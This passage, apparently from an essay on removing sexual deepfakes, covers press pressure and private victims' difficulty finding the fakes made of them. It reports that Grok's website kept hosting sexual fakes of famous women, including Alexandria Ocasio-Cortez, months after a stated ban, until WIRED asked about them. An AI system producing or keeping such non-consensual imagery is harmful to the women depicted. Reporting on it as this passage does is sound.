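Press attention can also speed removal. In mid-2026 Grok's website was still hosting sexual fakes of famous women, including the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, months after X's safety team said it prohibited them. The fakes disappeared shortly after WIRED asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The women's fame gave the magazine a reason to ask. A fake of a dental nurse on the same site would probably have stayed up until she found it.

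Finding the fake is the harder step for private women. A celebrity's fakes spread widely, leaving her many copies to remove. Cui and colleagues found the same celebrity in 38 separate threads. A private woman may have only one copy to remove, but in a thread she has never seen. The 48-hour deadline starts only when somebody makes a request, and many of the girls in Lancaster presumably did not know, in the months after the tip, that there were fakes to remove.
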